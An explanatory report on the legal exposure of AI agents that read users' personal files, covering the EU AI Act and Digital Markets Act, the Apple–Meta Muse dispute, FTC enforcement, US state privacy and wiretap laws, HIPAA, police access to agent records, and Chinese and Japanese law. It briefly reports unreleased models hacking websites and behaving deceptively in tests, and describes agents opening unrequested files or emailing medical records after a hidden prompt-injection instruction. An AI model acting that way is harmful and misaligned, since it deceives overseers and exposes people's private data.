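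An agent that an employer uses to assess staff performance from their files could count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for human oversight and record-keeping. Those requirements do not apply yet. An agent that only tidies the same files would normally fall outside them. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act.

### When competition law opens the device

The EU's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, requires large companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to give rivals free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. This requirement covers iOS, iPadOS, Android and Windows, which the Commission designated in 2023 and 2024, but not macOS. Apple therefore has more freedom to restrict agents on a Mac than on an iPhone.

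The conflict began before Muse existed. In December 2024, Apple warned that if it granted all of Meta's requests for access to its systems, Meta could read a user's messages and emails and see their photos. In March 2025, the European Commission told Apple to open several iPhone features to other companies' devices, so that a rival's smartwatch could display iPhone notifications, for example. Apple challenged the decision in court.

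Muse read Signal messages on Android through notifications. The decision concerns connected devices rather than agents, but Meta sells smart glasses and also makes Muse. If a company can receive notifications through its device and also runs an agent, whether the agent gets those notifications may depend on the company's own promises. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings that deal with AI directly, to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

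Apple and Google have an interest in calling their rivals dangerous. If only Siri can work across every app on an iPhone, people who would prefer another company's assistant have no real choice, so Apple's privacy argument also protects its business. But Apple is right that each company with access is one more that can end up with Tom's letter, and Tom didn't choose any of them.

The two laws are easier to reconcile than this dispute suggests. The Digital Markets Act can require Apple to open a feature, but it doesn't give Meta a legal basis for reading the data that the feature exposes, and Meta would still have to comply with the GDPR. The Act also allows gatekeepers such as Apple to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of their systems, although something can threaten Tom's privacy without threatening the integrity of an iPhone.

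A fair arrangement would apply the same limits to built-in and installed agents. If a rival's agent needed separate permission for each folder or app, Siri would too. That would weaken the complaint that Apple uses privacy to favour its own assistant and give iPhone owners more control over Siri. It would do less for Tom, whose privacy depends on what each vendor does with his letter once Ruth has agreed.

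## What legal risks arise in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a company whose agent reads Tom's hospital letter on an American computer needs no legal basis for doing so. The company's legal risk depends on what it told users, what kind of data the agent read, and which state the people concerned live in.

### Promises and fine print

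The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces privacy protections under a law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

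It would be straightforward deception for a vendor to advertise that its agent "reads your files only when you ask" if the agent also went through the Documents folder every night and sent the text to the vendor's servers. The FTC brought a similar case against Everalbum, which told users that its photo app would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. For most users, it was already on, and they could not turn it off. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face data and the models it had built with users' photos.

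The case would be harder if the vendor had designed the agent to open files only on request, but a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction led it to open others. The advertisement would still be wrong on those occasions, but the FTC might do better to argue that releasing such a poorly secured agent was unfair. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that weak data security can be an unfair practice. It is unclear how often an agent can go beyond what was requested before its maker becomes liable.

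Suppose another vendor promises only an assistant that "helps you stay organised", but states on page 30 of its terms that the agent may read any file on the computer. The closest precedent is the FTC's 2009 case against the retailer Sears, which paid consumers $10 to install "research" software. According to the FTC, Sears said the software would confidentially track their "online browsing", but it also collected the contents of online bank statements, prescription records and details of web-based emails, and tracked some activity unrelated to the internet. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement at the end of a multi-step registration.

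The FTC called this deceptive even though the agreement disclosed the tracking. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking* concludes from the settlement that companies must disclose substantial tracking early in the process and get people to opt in.

The vendor that was vague about its agent has better arguments than Sears had. Sears described its tracking too narrowly, whereas this vendor has said almost nothing about what its agent reads, and its users may also have seen a macOS prompt naming a folder. Sears also settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The FTC could reply that people who install an assistant expect it to open some files, but don't expect it to open all of them without being asked and send copies to a company. The FTC's argument seems stronger, but its case here is much less certain than its case against the vendor that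 made a false promise.

The FTC often responds to a company's first violation with an order rather than a fine. A privacy order typically lasts 20 years, and the company can be fined more than $53,000 each time it violates the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the legal power the FTC had used most often to recover consumers' money.

Meta is already under such an order, which followed a $5 billion penalty and bars it from misrepresenting how much control people have over the privacy of their information. Meta says Muse users have full control over which apps they connect, and because of the order, that claim carries more financial risk for Meta than it would for a start-up. The FTC would still have to prove that the claim was misleading, and Meta would answer that users granted the permissions Muse used. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

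### The 2026 subpoenas

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), citing an unnamed source. The incidents behind the investigation included cases where unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

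Reports on the subpoenas do not mention agents that read personal files. The subpoenas could still cover such agents, since both companies sell them, and the FTC would need marketing and privacy documents to prove a deception case like the one against the first vendor.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it did not name the companies. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies known to have received the document subpoenas. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, and receiving one does not mean that a company has been accused of breaking the law.

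### State and health-privacy laws

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and others protect particular kinds of data. The laws below have the clearest connection to file-reading agents.

| Law | What triggers it | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | A larger company, or one that trades heavily in data, handles Californians' personal data | The state privacy agency and attorney general; individuals only after certain data breaches | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving children under 16; $107 to $799 per person after a breach, or actual losses if higher |
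| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A company collects a face scan or voiceprint without written consent | The person concerned | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or intentional, or actual losses if higher |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Someone intercepts a message without the consent of anyone in the conversation | The people in the conversation; prosecutors | Up to $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is higher, or actual losses and the interceptor's profits; prison in criminal cases |
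| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Someone reads a message in transit, or records a confidential conversation, without everyone's consent | The people in the conversation; prosecutors | $5,000 per violation or three times actual losses; fines or prison in criminal cases |
| HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law | A health provider, insurer or their contractor discloses patient data improperly | The federal health department and state attorneys general | From under $150 to over $70,000 per violation, with a yearly cap of a little over $2 million for repeated violations of one rule |

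California's privacy law treats the contents of mail, email and texts as sensitive unless the company was the intended recipient. An agent's vendor was not the intended recipient of Tom's letter. Since January 2026, companies have had to assess the risks before they start processing sensitive data in a new way. On a plain reading, Meta therefore needed an assessment before it launched Muse in September. The public cannot easily check whether Meta did one, because companies do not have to publish their assessments and the first summaries are not due at the privacy agency until April 2028.

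From January 2027, California will also regulate automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Companies that let software make such decisions with little human involvement will have to notify people beforehand and often let them opt out. An employer's agent that rejects some job applications probably makes this kind of decision, but an agent that sorts receipts does not.

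If Tom lived in California, he could ask the vendor what data it held about him. He might not be able to make the vendor delete it, because the right to deletion covers only data collected from the person, and the vendor got his letter from Ruth. He could sue only if poor security had exposed certain unencrypted data. A prompt injection that emailed his medical records to a stranger might give him grounds to sue, but this theory is untested.

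Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act can apply to the measurements that software takes from a photograph to recognise a face, but not to the photograph alone. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over its photo-tagging feature, so the legal risk is well established for a cloud agent that groups people's photos by face. The risk is less clear for a model that describes a picture as "two people on a beach" without measuring anyone's face.

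Legal risk also depends on where the data is processed. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not collect the face and fingerprint data that iPhones kept on the device. Strangers in a user's photos may have weaker claims than the user, because another court ruled in 2024 that the law did not cover Facebook's face data on non-users if that data could not be used to identify them.

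Judges have reached different outcomes in recent voiceprint cases against Meta. In June 2026, a judge let an Illinois woman's claims continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). In September, a judge dismissed another proposed class action because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Terms that few people read can therefore defeat a user's lawsuit, even where the FTC might call them inadequate.

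**Other people's messages.** Federal wiretap law normally allows an interception if one person in the conversation consents. Ma reported that Muse reminded an employee to answer a Signal message from her sister. Meta could rely on the employee's consent if she had knowingly allowed the access. California requires everyone's consent, so her permission would not have been enough if her sister had been in California.

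A plaintiff would still have to show that Muse read the message in transit. Opening a letter saved in the Documents folder is not interception in any ordinary sense. Reading a notification as a message arrives comes closer to interception, but by then the phone has received and decrypted the text.

Vendors can also argue that the agent is only the user's tool, like a tape recorder. In August 2025, a federal judge in California rejected a similar argument early in a case about an AI system that took pizza orders by phone. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that the judge adopted the "capability" approach, under which a vendor counts as an outsider to the conversation if it can use the contents for its own purposes. A consumer agent's vendor would be vulnerable under that approach if its terms allow training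 on messages, though other judges ask whether the vendor actually used the contents.

A January 2026 ruling in Illinois was more favourable to vendors. A federal judge dismissed a case about AI and recorded calls, but allowed the plaintiff to try again. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the court distinguished the case from those in which a company used intercepted messages to target advertising, a purpose separate from the service itself. By that reasoning, an agent that reads messages to summarise them for the user carries less legal risk than one that reads them to build an advertising profile.

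**Health records at work.** Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks a consumer agent to tidy a Downloads folder full of patients' letters. HIPAA lets the clinic share those letters with a contractor that has signed an agreement to protect them, but a consumer agent's standard terms do not normally include such an agreement. The clinic would have to treat the disclosure as a breach and tell the patients within 60 days, unless it could show a low probability that the data had been compromised. These duties are well established and do not depend on how a court views agents.

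HIPAA does not cover the copy of Tom's letter that Ruth keeps at home, or most sick notes in an employer's personnel files. Washington state's My Health My Data Act fills part of the gap. Companies must get consent to collect health data they do not need for a service the person requested, and individuals can sue over violations.

### Investigations and lawsuits so far

The most relevant investigation concerns Muse, Meta's AI agent. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced the multi-state investigation on 23 November 2026 without naming the other states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). His office demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data, how it verifies ages, and whether it creates a profile "for every person in the user's life". Meta has 30 days to respond, and the investigation has not yet produced findings.

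96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes still-unproven reports that Muse exposed bank balances through shared chat links. The question about profiles may matter more because it concerns people who never installed Muse, and it is uncertain how far a consumer protection law would cover them.

Private lawsuits can be difficult to win. In *Thele v. Google*, two users accused the company of turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default and tracking their communications without consent. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users had not shown that Gemini harmed them (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). The judge let them file a revised complaint (MLex, *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge*, 2026).

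Inside Class Actions, a blog by defence lawyers, concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did with their data, not just what it could do. This is consistent with the pizza ruling, where the vendor's capability mattered only in deciding whether it was an outsider to the conversation. Someone suing over a file agent would first need evidence that it had opened their files, and usually only the vendor has that evidence. State attorneys general can demand such records before they sue, so they are better placed than users to bring the first strong case.

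Other lawsuits involve the same products but not their access to files:

- A South Carolina business owner sued Meta for $75,000 in November after it disabled his company's Facebook pages. He had connected Muse to them, and Meta's moderation system suspected the agent of being a hacker, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026).
- A police and fire pension fund sued Microsoft on 12 June, alleging that it had misled investors about Copilot, as Romero (2026) reported in *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI*.
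- Dozens of people are suing Meta over private videos from its smart glasses. They have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be filmed, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

The bystanders are in much the same position as Tom, so a ruling on their claims could influence later cases about agents. A group of state attorneys general has also been investigating OpenAI's handling of user data since at least June, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). The group's known requests concern advertising, user data and the protection of minors, not local files. No one appears to have filed a privacy lawsuit yet over Recall's screenshots or Copilot's access to personal folders.

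### Who else can obtain an agent's records?

An agent can leave file copies, summaries and logs on a vendor's servers, and police can demand them from the vendor without going to the user. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US federal law, sets the procedure. Investigators can get a customer's name, payment details and login times with a subpoena, which normally doesn't need a judge's approval. They need a court order for most other records and, in practice, a warrant for the contents of messages and files. A judge can issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

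Agent logs are hard to classify as either records or contents. A list of the times when an agent ran is a record, but a revealing file name could arguably count as content. The law's protection of stored contents also depends partly on whether the provider may use them for anything beyond storage and processing. If a vendor's terms allow training on users' files, someone seeking those files could argue that the protection does not apply. Both questions remain unsettled for agents.

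Police can also search the user's own device with a warrant. In a 2026 fraud case in New York, investigators who searched Bradley Heppner's property found documents he had created with Claude while preparing his defence. The judge ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect the documents, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. A person who asks an agent to organise papers for a lawyer could face the same argument, although a court might rule differently if the agent worked under the lawyer's direction.

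In a civil dispute such as a divorce, the other side can demand files from the user, who must produce relevant material they control, including copies in the cloud. It generally cannot make the vendor hand over the contents of those files. However, vendors may have to produce users' data in their own lawsuits. In January 2026, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

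Running the model locally reduces what a vendor can disclose, and so does using a service that keeps no copy of the data, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Neither helps if the agent leaves a detailed log on a laptop that police later seize. Storing data in another country offers less protection than people might expect, because a 2018 US law requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it.

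### China and Japan

In China, a user's permission may not be enough for an agent to take data from other companies' apps. A Beijing court ruled in 2016 that the networking app Maimai needed permission from both the social network Weibo and its users to obtain the users' data through Weibo's developer interface. Since October 2025, China's competition law has also banned companies from getting around technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. If a phone agent such as Doubao evaded WeChat's block, WeChat's owner could try to use both the ruling and the law against it, even if the user had agreed. The outcome is uncertain because this would extend rules about company databases to an assistant acting for one person.

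Chinese privacy law applies more directly to ordinary files. It requires separate consent for sensitive data such as health and financial records, and fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, also bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. None of these provisions is specific to agents on personal devices.

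Since December 2025, a Japanese law on smartphone software has required Apple and Google to let other companies' apps use operating system functions on terms equivalent to their own, which could help rival agents compete with Siri and Gemini. Violations can cost 20% of the relevant sales. Unlike the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Japanese law expressly allows companies to refuse access to protect users' information, if no less restrictive measure would work. Apple would therefore have a clearer legal basis in Japan for denying an outside agent access to messages, but it would have to explain why narrower access, such as to one chosen conversation, would not protect people well enough.
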